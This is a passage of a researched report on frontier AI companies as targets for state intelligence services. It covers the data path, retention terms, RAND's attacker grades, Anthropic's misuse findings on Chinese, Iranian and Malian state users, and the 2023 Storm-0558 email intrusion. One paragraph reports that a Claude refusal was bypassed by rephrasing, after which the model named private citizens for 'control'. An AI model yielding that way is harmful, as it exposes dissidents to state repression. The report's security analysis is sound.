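# Frontier AI companies as a collection target for state intelligence services: what they hold, how it can be taken, and what risk remains for customers

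## What a frontier AI company holds and who might want it

A frontier AI company develops the most capable AI models and sells access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading examples, and their customers include government departments, banks, hospitals, law firms and individuals. Customers ask the models questions, upload contracts, link their mailboxes and let AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps) work through their source code. With few exceptions, the company's computers must hold this material in readable form while processing it.

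Intelligence services gather secrets about foreign governments, companies and individuals. An AI company that serves thousands of these targets already holds some of those secrets. How much an intelligence service could take depends on where customers' text is readable and for how long, both of which AI companies detail in their published terms. Intelligence services don't publish their plans for such data, so any account of what they might do with it is an inference from what the data contains.

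### From the user's device to the model and back

Suppose an official in a trade ministry attaches a draft tariff offer to a chat and asks for a summary. The app on the official's laptop assembles a prompt, which is everything sent to the model in one request. It includes the question, the file, standing instructions, results from any tools and usually the earlier conversation, so anyone who reads the tenth prompt of a chat can usually read the first nine as well.

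The laptop encrypts the prompt and sends it to the network edge, the outermost servers that accept traffic for the AI company. An eavesdropper on the line sees only the addresses, timing and size of the traffic. The prompt is decrypted at the edge. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, for this step, and Cloudflare decrypts requests to OpenAI's US and European addresses inside the region the customer chose. So the first machine after the laptop to hold the unencrypted tariff offer may belong to a subcontractor that processes customer data for the AI company.

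A gateway behind the edge checks the account or access key, counts usage for billing, and picks a model and a data centre. Here the company records metadata, the facts about a request other than its text: who sent it, when, from where, to which model and how long it was. The data centre may be abroad. Anthropic stores data in the United States, but by default it may route traffic through selected countries in Europe, Asia and Australia, and it may carry out safety review and incident response wherever it or its affiliates operate.

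Automated safety classifiers scan the prompt, and later the answer, for misuse, even for customers whose text the company has promised not to store.

During inference, when the trained model is run, the processors need the prompt in readable form in their memory, and they turn it into large arrays of intermediate numbers. Companies keep these arrays for a while so that a follow-up question that begins with the same text takes less computation. OpenAI may encrypt them and store them beside the processor for up to 24 hours. *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a Google cache that holds prompts and answers in memory for up to 24 hours. For some models, Google writes the derived arrays to disk for the same period when memory is full. Customers can switch both caches off.

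Attackers can also get in through the software around the model. In late 2022, attackers published a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library (Smith and Ingram, 2025, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*). It reached people who had installed a test version of the library and sent out their usernames, system settings and files from their home directories. The package did not collect prompts from a frontier company, but a similar one on an inference server would run on the same machine that processes them.

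If the model calls a web search or another outside tool, part of the prompt leaves the company, and the outside service's retention rules apply to that part. The answer returns through the gateway and the edge. Copies of the prompt and the answer can remain in the saved conversation and in an abuse log, which the company keeps to investigate misuse.

People read some of the data that remains. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns users of Google's consumer assistant not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Some reviewers work for outside firms, and Google detaches the chats from the account before passing them on. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is stricter for the company's most capable models. It promises that by default no employee can read retained conversations, that a small approved group can open flagged ones, and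 that a log the reviewers cannot alter records each access. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that when a business customer deletes a file from its ChatGPT library, a backup copy may survive for up to 30 more days.

Subcontractors appear at nearly all of these points. OpenAI listed 19 in July 2026, including six cloud providers, a data warehouse and several customer support firms. OpenAI may send samples of flagged content to outside moderators supplied by TaskUs and Accenture. TaskUs processes data in the Philippines, and Accenture does so in the Philippines, the United States and Canada. Anthropic listed 20 subcontractors the same month, according to a copy of its list saved by ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms. Six companies serve both vendors: Cloudflare, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Intercom and WorkOS. An intruder in one of the first four could in principle reach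 customers of both. Intercom handles support cases and WorkOS handles logins, so a break-in at either would yield less.

### The classes of data

The material that builds up along this path falls into seven classes, which differ in how long they last and what they reveal.

| Data class | What it contains | A documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Text of each request and reply, usually with earlier turns | OpenAI's abuse logs may hold both |
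| Uploaded files and connected accounts | Documents, images and recordings; mailboxes and other services that the user links | Google may collect contacts, call logs and screen content through the Gemini mobile app |
| Agent contexts | Working material that an agent sends to the model while it acts: source code, directory listings, often access keys | Google's code-repair agent stores code snippets and proposed changes during a scan |
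| Fine-tuning data | Examples that a customer supplies to adapt a model to its own work | OpenAI keeps fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them |
| Metadata | Sender, time, place, model and length of each request | OpenAI gathers usage statistics and analytics |
| Account and billing records | Names, addresses, employers, payments, identity checks | ConductAtlas' copy of Anthropic's list includes two firms that verify identities |
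| Files on suspected misuse | Flagged prompts, classifier scores, findings about suspect accounts | Anthropic searches retained prompts for signs of state-sponsored espionage |

Frontier AI companies hold documents and account records, as ordinary cloud storage providers do, but they also hold users' questions, which show what those users don't know or are about to decide. Agent contexts, a newer kind of record, can include material that a user would never type into a chat. A programmer who asks for help with one function pastes in that function, but an agent repairing the same program may read the whole project, including a settings file that contains a database password.

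### How long the companies keep it

Data retention terms depend on the type of customer. Anthropic sets out its terms for private users in *How long do you store my data?* and for businesses in *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Google has separate rules for its cloud customers. The periods below applied in late 2026. An API is the interface through which customers' programs send requests.

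| Customer | Normal period | Flagged or reviewed content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer where security or the law requires it |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; files and stored conversations until the customer deletes them | Longer where the law requires it or to protect the service or others from harm |
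| Anthropic, consumers | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic, businesses | API up to 30 days; saved chats until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Google, consumers | 18 months, adjustable from 3 months to no limit; 72 hours if the user turns saving off | Up to 3 years after human review |
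| Google, cloud customers using most Google models | Caches up to 24 hours | Up to 90 days; customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt |

Businesses can often negotiate how long their data is kept. OpenAI lets qualifying organisations set their own retention period, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Courts can override any of these limits. In 2025, a court order in The New York Times's copyright suit required OpenAI to keep consumer and API content indefinitely. The order ended on September 26 of that year.

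The last column shows that content flagged by a classifier is kept longest. Classifiers look for hacking, weapons and dangerous biology, so a government analyst who studies foreign malware or a laboratory that works on pathogens may well trigger them for legitimate reasons. The flagged content therefore probably includes a larger share of sensitive work than a random sample of traffic would, although none of the three companies publishes figures that would confirm or refute this.

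Zero data retention is a setting under which the company does not store prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenAI grants it on application. The setting covers the plain request interfaces but not uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs, hosted agents or stored conversations. OpenAI also keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. It reserves the right to withdraw the setting for particular customers and models after written notice. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that human reviewers cannot read unless the law requires it. Alternatively, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep and read the content its classifiers flag. The setting applies to what OpenAI calls "customer content" but not to "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and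 support requests, so a ministry that uses it still leaves a record of who works with the model and when.

On Google's cloud, data retention depends largely on whose model the customer picks. When a customer uses Anthropic's or OpenAI's top models there, Google logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days unless the model's maker approves an exemption. The customer's own encryption keys do not protect those logs. Customers of Google's own models who want zero retention must turn off caching and avoid certain features, such as grounding answers in Google Search, which leaves queries in Google's logs for up to three days. No setting prevents this.

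During 2026, the strongest models became the hardest to use without data retention. On June 9, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even from customers who had zero data retention for older models. It argued that some misuse, such as a state espionage campaign, becomes visible only across many requests. OpenAI responded on August 19 with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previews a system in which software looks for such patterns while the content stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with keys the customer holds. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two policies.

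Two weeks later Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement. Willing (2026) reported the change as a retreat in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, a headline that overstates it. In late November Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default retention period for these models and their successors. Eligible customers can have zero retention for internal business applications during a transition. They are then to move to the arrangement described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account.

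The disagreement matters for espionage because foreign spies would like to read the same month of prompts that a company keeps to catch them. Moving the prompts to each customer's cloud breaks up one large target, but each customer must then defend its own part.

### What a service could do with the data

Learning secrets is the most obvious use. A rival government that reads the tariff offer learns what the ministry will propose. It may learn more from the official's follow-up questions ("what if they refuse the second clause?"), which show where the ministry expects trouble and what it might give up. The same holds for a company preparing a takeover or a laboratory that cannot get an experiment to work.

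An intelligence service can also use customer data to choose whom to approach as a possible agent. Account records connect names to employers, and metadata show who in an organisation uses a model heavily and at what hours. Private chats can reveal debts, illness or anger at an employer, which recruiters of agents have long looked for. Once the service has a list of people to approach, it can discard most of the text.

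Stolen data can also open other systems. An access key in an AI agent's context may work on the customer's own servers, where the customer keeps its main archive. Google's consumer notice says the browser that Gemini operates for a user may store cookies containing website login information, and a thief who copies a valid cookie can often enter the site without a password. Attackers already value such credentials. Anthropic reports misuse of AI models in which someone had stolen or misappropriated its business customers' credentials. It does not attribute those thefts to states, and it describes the thieves as wanting to use the models.

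The companies' files on suspected misuse are particularly valuable for counterintelligence, which involves finding out what other services know, whom they watch and how they work. Spies also use commercial models, and the companies look for them. A service that could read the companies' findings would learn which of its own accounts they had discovered and how. It could then abandon the exposed operators and keep the rest. These files are also much smaller than the collection of prompts, and company staff have already sorted them.

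How a service collects depends on which of these it wants. Bulk collection takes everything and searches it later, while targeted collection seeks chosen people or organisations. Metadata suits bulk collection because it takes little space and shows patterns across millions of accounts. Text used to suit it badly because somebody had to read it, but a language model can now sort large numbers of prompts by subject and sender. Targeted collection needs less access. To get the tariff offer, a service needs only one account, and a stolen password may be enough to get into it.

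How long a company retains data determines how far back an intruder can see. If it keeps logs for *R* days and the intruder's dwell time (time in the system before removal) is *D* days, the intruder can collect up to *R* + *D* days of traffic. For example, 30-day logs and a 60-day dwell time expose up to 90 days. Under zero data retention, *R* is zero, or one day where caches persist, and the intruder must capture each request as it passes. For consumer chats kept until the user deletes them, *R* can be the whole life of the account.

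### RAND's scale of attackers, and where it fits badly

Not every attacker can reach every point on the path. The most widely used framework comes from RAND, a US research organisation, which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies (RAND, 2024). It sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attacks of the same-numbered grade.

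| Grade | Typical operation | People and time | Budget up to | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic effort by a professional | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | About 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
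| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | About 1,000 experts, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The grades mark thresholds on a continuous scale, and each includes the abilities of those below it. RAND stresses that even the most advanced states mount OC5 operations infrequently. It also warns against treating the budgets as the price of each operation, because a state that has already built its tools and networks pays far less for the next operation than the full cost of developing them.

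RAND then listed 38 ways to attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and had experts score how feasible each would be for each grade of attacker. They judged eight likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for the top two grades. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers but agreed much less about strong ones. Many experts with a national security background said that the great majority of top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence of how many there have been.

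All of this concerns the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND focused on them partly because a company has a fair chance of protecting them. Weights fill terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. Few people need to read them in full, and most work with them can go through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy.

Customer data lack these advantages. A page of plain text takes about three kilobytes, so one terabyte would hold more than 300 million pages, and stealing the tariff offer would not trigger an alarm for large transfers. Similarly, RAND left a model's architecture, its structural design, out of its study partly because an engineer can memorize it. Customer text also exists unencrypted in many places at once: at the edge, in the classifiers, in processor memory, and wherever a moderator or support worker opens a case. Even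 a partial theft can be enough, because a tenth of a ministry's prompts may include the important ones, while a tenth of the weights is not a working model.

Several entries on RAND's list therefore matter more for customer data than for weights, including less secure copies of sensitive data, vendors with access to information, and bribes. Others, such as attempts to reconstruct a model by querying it, don't apply. The scores also assume a victim with SL1 protection, roughly that of an average technology company. A frontier company should be better protected, but some of its subcontractors may not be.

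A single security level therefore cannot describe how well a company protects its customers. A vendor could guard its weights at SL4 while a support contractor holds readable excerpts of customer conversations at SL1 or SL2, where an OC3 group could steal them. Reading all live traffic for months without detection would probably require a group at OC4 or above. RAND's scale also assumes a foreign state that breaks in secretly. RAND notes that protection will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. The difference is even greater for customer data, because a government with legal authority over the company can order it to hand the data over.

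## What AI companies' logs reveal about governments and their secrets

AI companies search their own logs for misuse and sometimes publish what they find, so outsiders occasionally see what a thief would see. The most detailed account so far, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026), covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the users worked for police forces, security services or arms developers, many of them in China, Iran and Russia, where Anthropic does not offer its Claude models. The investigators used what these users had typed, account records, public sources and occasionally tips. They could often tell what kind of office a user worked in, whom it was watching and which tools it had, and a foreign intelligence service with the same logs could learn much the same things.

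### What the state users gave away

Anthropic assessed that one cluster of accounts belonged to people in China's local security apparatus. All three users worked on what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to collect social media posts, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. Claude refused to help a police academy student with a weekly stability report, but the student rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens and sorted them into categories of "control", such as coercive questioning and close monitoring.

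The third user was a local state security bureau, part of China's civilian intelligence service. It had Claude write daily briefings, in the government's own format, on dissidents abroad and human rights organisations. It then drafted an internal manual on using AI for this work, on an American company's servers, including a prompt that tells the model to act as an intelligence analyst serving the Chinese state. The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and looked into the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. A Canadian counterintelligence officer who read these logs in time would have learned that the bureau was scouting the Vancouver march and, from the manual, how it divides its work between people and software.

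Another group of accounts compiled dossiers on religious figures across Asia: Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations, and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The operator gave Claude the office's templates, which covered the target's activities related to China, any scandals, and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", a term that Communist Party officials use for leverage over a person. The operator also gathered birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of places of worship. One user mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state. A foreign service that obtained the dossiers would learn whom the office was watching. The blank templates would be useful for longer, because they show what the office looks for in any target.

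This case became known for Anthropic's claim that the unit once comprised many teams of analysts and has shrunk to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) both repeat the claim. However, it appears only in Anthropic's overview of trends. The case study describes one operator running four lines of work and gives no count of dossiers or former staff. Anthropic doesn't explain where the figure comes from. If it comes from something the operator typed, it deserves some doubt, since people have reasons to exaggerate their own unit's output.

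Iranian users exposed more of their technical systems. Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two units, which it linked with high confidence to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Both units logged their findings in a central case-management system called Arman. One unit wanted a new web interface for Arman and gave Claude the system's source code. Anthropic could therefore report that a file in Arman holds a person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab marked "action". It also learned that the unit had seven departments, with offices across Iran's provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The second unit, in the city of Qom, had Claude build a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and harvested the identities of social media users.

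For a foreign intelligence service, Arman's source code may be the most valuable item in all 16 accounts, because it could help hackers break into the system and read every file in it.

Mali's state intelligence service exposed the design of a national surveillance system to Anthropic through one Claude user. A consultant, probably in Bamako, used Claude to design Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It flags people who use encryption, infers secret meetings and recognises speakers by voice when they change SIM cards. The operator had the warrant check removed from the component that writes dossiers on phone numbers. The finished platform runs on local machines with local models, so Claude did not analyse the dossiers, and banning the consultant did not stop the platform. But the design work passed through Anthropic's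 servers, and anyone who read it would know what the platform can detect and could plan around it.

### How Anthropic decides whom a user works for

All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company published no full conversations and chose these cases because they were notable rather than typical. It also has an interest in the conclusion of its chapter on biological research, which is that safe access to the strongest models requires checks on who the user is and some data retention. Many customers dislike this policy, and Anthropic had recently relaxed it.

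Anthropic attributes users to states by combining several kinds of clues. Staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location with VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. But they repeatedly named their institutions, cities and jobs in conversation, and their documents carried official footers. Public sources confirmed some of the roles. In the Chinese cases, analysts compared users' targets and vocabulary with the known priorities of state bodies. They also found that two of the "stability maintenance" users shared a commercial VPN exit. In another case, a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic.

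Anthropic has high confidence that two groups of accounts behind a Chinese briefing operation belonged to the same user, but only medium confidence that this user was a contractor with government clients. Linking accounts is apparently easier than identifying who a user works for. Users also lie about themselves. One claimed to be a supplier to the US defence industry, but Anthropic believes it was connected to a Chinese arms manufacturer. Anthropic's account also has small inconsistencies, such as calling the police academy user a student in one place and an academic in another.

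An intelligence service that stole the logs would be less affected by these uncertainties than Anthropic is, because it could check names, phone numbers and office addresses against its own files, which no AI company can do.

### Questions, failures and second thoughts

People write prompts while they are still working something out, which is not true of most documents that spies steal. Several of Anthropic's cases show what more spies could learn from prompts as a result.

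Days after a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon for use against drone swarms became public, a Chinese defence writer who led a team of three asked an AI model about it. Over many sessions, the writer tried to work out which device generated the microwaves and who supplied it, assigning a probability to each candidate. The best guess would go into a briefing for Chinese leaders. The questions also show what the Chinese side did not know, and by reading them the weapon's owners would learn which supplier needs better protection.

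The logs also record failures and weaknesses. A cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. The suspected Chinese arms manufacturer had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer after each draft of a proposal for an anti-torpedo system. Readers of the final proposal, which ran to more than 200 pages, would see a polished case for the weapon, but the conversations also contain a list of its weak points.

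A researcher who was redesigning toxins under a national programme used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions vague. Anthropic could still tell that the work covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein of a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. Anthropic concludes more generally that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" when they work with a model.

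These cases may overstate how much the logs usually reveal. Anthropic picked cases in which users had given a lot away, and careful users presumably appear less often. Some of the richest material was in uploaded documents, such as the religious desk's templates and Arman's source code, which a thief could also have taken from the office that owned them. The weapons developers split their work across many sessions so that no single one showed the whole programme. A platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, sent their traffic through a service with zero data retention to hide its content.

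Prompts also show what one employee is trying to do, which may not be what the state intends. Some of the platform's customers wanted help with a grant application for work on the chikungunya virus at a military institute. According to The Next Web, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. The scientists may not have known either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

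The lesson therefore applies best to working-level facts such as targets, methods, obstacles and gaps in knowledge. A month of prompts from a ministry may be less useful for understanding its strategy than one memo from the minister.

### Sifting stolen text

An intelligence service that stole millions of prompts would still have to find the few that matter. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, argues that the cost of analysts' time has protected people from such searches more than secrecy has, since the data often exist. The team's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests how far models remove that protection.

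The team simulated social media posts and messages from two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, and turned them into 200 tasks. A model had to work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person, then sort the people into those worth watching, their close associates and bystanders. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take a human analyst two and a half hours to read and far longer to analyse. Claude Mythos Preview produced a complete assessment in about 11 minutes.

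At that speed, one copy of the model would need about 183 hours for 1,000 files of the same length, and 100 copies working in parallel would need less than two. A person would need 2,500 hours, more than a working year, just to read them.

The test measured speed more convincingly than judgement. No human analysts did the same tasks, so the scores only rank the models against each other. Anthropic also concedes that the simulated posts are repetitive and artificial. A second test used a week of real posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users in 2010, with names replaced by codes. The best model's median error in guessing where a user lived was 20 kilometres. For 135 users, or 8 percent, at least one of six models guessed within a kilometre, though Anthropic attributes 23 of those hits mostly to luck. Most of the others had mentioned a dormitory, a venue or a street, but for 17 the only clues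 were things like slang, local sports teams and transit lines. Detaching a conversation from its account, as Google does before human review, will therefore not always hide who wrote it.

State users already sift text this way. A group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian intelligence hacking group, used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to process messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and find people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters. The resulting profiles included money trouble, separation from family and disillusionment.

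Anthropic has also searched its own logs in bulk, reviewing 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An intruder with logs from the same 30 days could run a similar search for any country's institutions, including American ones.

An intelligence service would not need an American model to link accounts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run privately, did this about as well as the best models on the easy and medium tasks and fell behind only on the hard ones. Klein told Axios that some banned users have already moved to open models.

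Errors limit how well a model can pick out officials' prompts from a large stolen set. Suppose a thief has ten million prompts, of which 1,000 come from officials of interest, and a model that wrongly flags one irrelevant prompt in a hundred. The model would flag about 100,000 irrelevant prompts and at most 1,000 relevant ones. A thief who also has account records can avoid most of these false hits by first selecting accounts with government email addresses and reading only their prompts, which is one reason metadata and text are worth more together.

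Klein also told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. The Red Team expects cheaper analysis to expose a larger group of people. The two views are compatible if governments keep the same categories of target but monitor more people in each. For example, a service that once read a minister's mail could also read the prompts of the minister's interns.

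### Why a spy would want the investigation files

Anthropic publishes only part of what it holds. Its internal files presumably list each account the company has tied to a user, the signals that exposed the account and what the company told governments. Anthropic says it is still mapping a wider account network behind one of the Chinese operations.

A foreign service that runs 40 accounts and finds 12 of them in the stolen files could keep those 12 running to mislead the company. It would know that the company had not linked the other 28 to it at the time of the theft, and it could stop the habits that gave the 12 away. It would also get the company's findings on other countries' operations. A Chinese service, for example, would get a description of Arman.

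There is no public evidence that state hackers have reached AI companies' files on AI misuse, but they reached comparable records at other companies in two earlier intrusions.

In January 2010, Google announced that it had detected an attack from China the previous month and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property. It said they had also got into two Gmail accounts and seen account details and subject lines, but not the emails themselves. In May 2013, The Washington Post reported a more serious loss. Current and former US officials told the paper that the hackers had also reached a database with years of information about US surveillance orders. Google kept the database to track court orders to hand over suspects' messages, including some from the secret court that approves surveillance of foreign spies.

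A Chinese service with that list would know which of its people in the United States the FBI had found. It could then warn them, get them out of the country, or use them to pass on false information. The officials thought the hackers broke in to identify these people. It remains unclear how much the hackers learned, and Google did not confirm the report.

The evidence is firmer on Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government attributes to China. China denies involvement. In October 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the group had entered the networks of several US telephone and internet companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and had probably reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps, which a 1994 US law requires telephone companies to make possible. In November, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that Chinese hackers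 had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. The New York Times reported that the hackers had obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring.

The phone list is a good guide to what an intelligence service would want from an AI company. It is tiny compared with the call records, and a Chinese officer could check it for their own service's numbers within a day. Numbers missing from the list are as useful as those on it, because they indicate which agents the FBI has not found.

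AI companies' investigation files are in one respect more attractive to thieves than wiretap lists, because they may describe state operations that no one else has discovered yet. A government orders a wiretap on someone it already suspects, whereas Anthropic often finds state users through its own monitoring and tells the authorities afterwards. AI companies also receive legal orders for users' data, and their records of those orders would interest the same thieves as Google's did.

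### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

In 2026, AI companies began to accumulate another kind of secret, the unpatched flaws that their models have found in widely used software. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 were confirmed but not yet reported.

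Such a list would be valuable to an attacker because it can include flaws as serious as one that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The flaw, now patched, could have let an attacker forge certificates and set up a fake bank or email site that looked genuine to the victim's device.

Critics doubt some of the numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. Anthropic says that releasing details before the patches are out would help attackers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's public ledger about five months into the project. Anthropic counted 26,153 findings by then, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed.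 Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

The 23,417 findings that had not reached the ledger would matter most to a spy. Many will turn out to be duplicates, harmless bugs or mistakes, but if only one in ten is a real and usable flaw, a thief still gets more than 2,000. The list loses value over time because other people find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

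Customers' prompts also contain such flaws. Cloudflare, which decrypts incoming requests for OpenAI, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. If the model's developer stored that work, an intruder could use it to break into the machines that decrypt other customers' prompts. Logs of hostile users' work contain flaws too. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably in Changsha, had Claude examine the software of network appliances around the clock. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. The group kept its finished exploits in a private collection, but Anthropic could see the work that produced them.

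Cryptographic weaknesses are rarer and potentially far more valuable, because one can affect every product that relies on the same mathematics. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should withstand future quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

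Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, distinguishes these findings from Anthropic's published work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods. Neither the companies nor the government has said which standards the secret findings affect, or whether the findings break those standards or only weaken them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how serious the findings are, although the agencies agree that there is no immediate and widespread threat.

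A foreign service could use this knowledge to read years of encrypted traffic it had already recorded, if the weakness turned out to be practical to exploit. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Replacing the encryption now would not protect data they had already collected. Even the name of the affected standard would help a foreign service, because its mathematicians would know where to look.

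Alarms for large transfers help protect model weights but do little to protect these findings, because the core of a mathematical weakness might fit on a few pages or in one researcher's memory. At least two companies and parts of the US government now hold the findings, so a thief could try several places. The companies do not expect secrecy to last. They warn that American labs are not the only ones doing such research, and they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, starting with the critical ones.

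## How state hackers read Microsoft customers' email in 2023

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read mail belonging to 22 organisations and 503 personal account holders on Microsoft's servers. Although it involved email rather than AI prompts, this is one of the best-documented cases of state-linked hackers collecting customers' data from inside a vendor. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of officials and private-sector experts, consulted 20 organisations, including Microsoft, its main competitors and several victims.

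Investigators link Storm-0558 to the Chinese government and have tracked it for more than 20 years. Google has connected at least one entity tied to the group with the hackers who broke into Google in 2009. Those hackers reportedly reached Google's list of surveillance orders. They also wanted to know which engineers wrote the login software and where companies kept the keys it used.

### From one stolen key to any mailbox

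When someone logs in to an online mailbox, an identity system checks the password and any second proof, such as a code from a phone. It then issues an access token, a short piece of data that names the user and what the user may open, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore create a token for any user and open that user's mailbox without logging in.

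Storm-0558 had such a key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft's business identity system replaced its keys automatically, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual work, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

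The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, such as Hotmail accounts. A programming mistake let it open business and government mailboxes too, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). In 2018, Microsoft began publishing details of its consumer and business keys in one place, because customers wanted programs that worked with both kinds of account. Servers then had to check both that a listed key had signed the token and that the key matched the type of account. Microsoft's code library checked only the signature. When the mail system switched to the common list in 2022, its developers assumed the library made both checks.

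With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, but it opened very few. The US victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. Some of the State Department accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

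Microsoft believes the group weighed what it wanted against the risk of detection. The Board adds that the group seems to have put valuable and urgent targets first. Each additional mailbox gave someone another chance to notice, and the key would become useless once Microsoft blocked it. An intelligence service with access to every customer's email may therefore still choose to read only a few hundred accounts.

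### How one customer noticed

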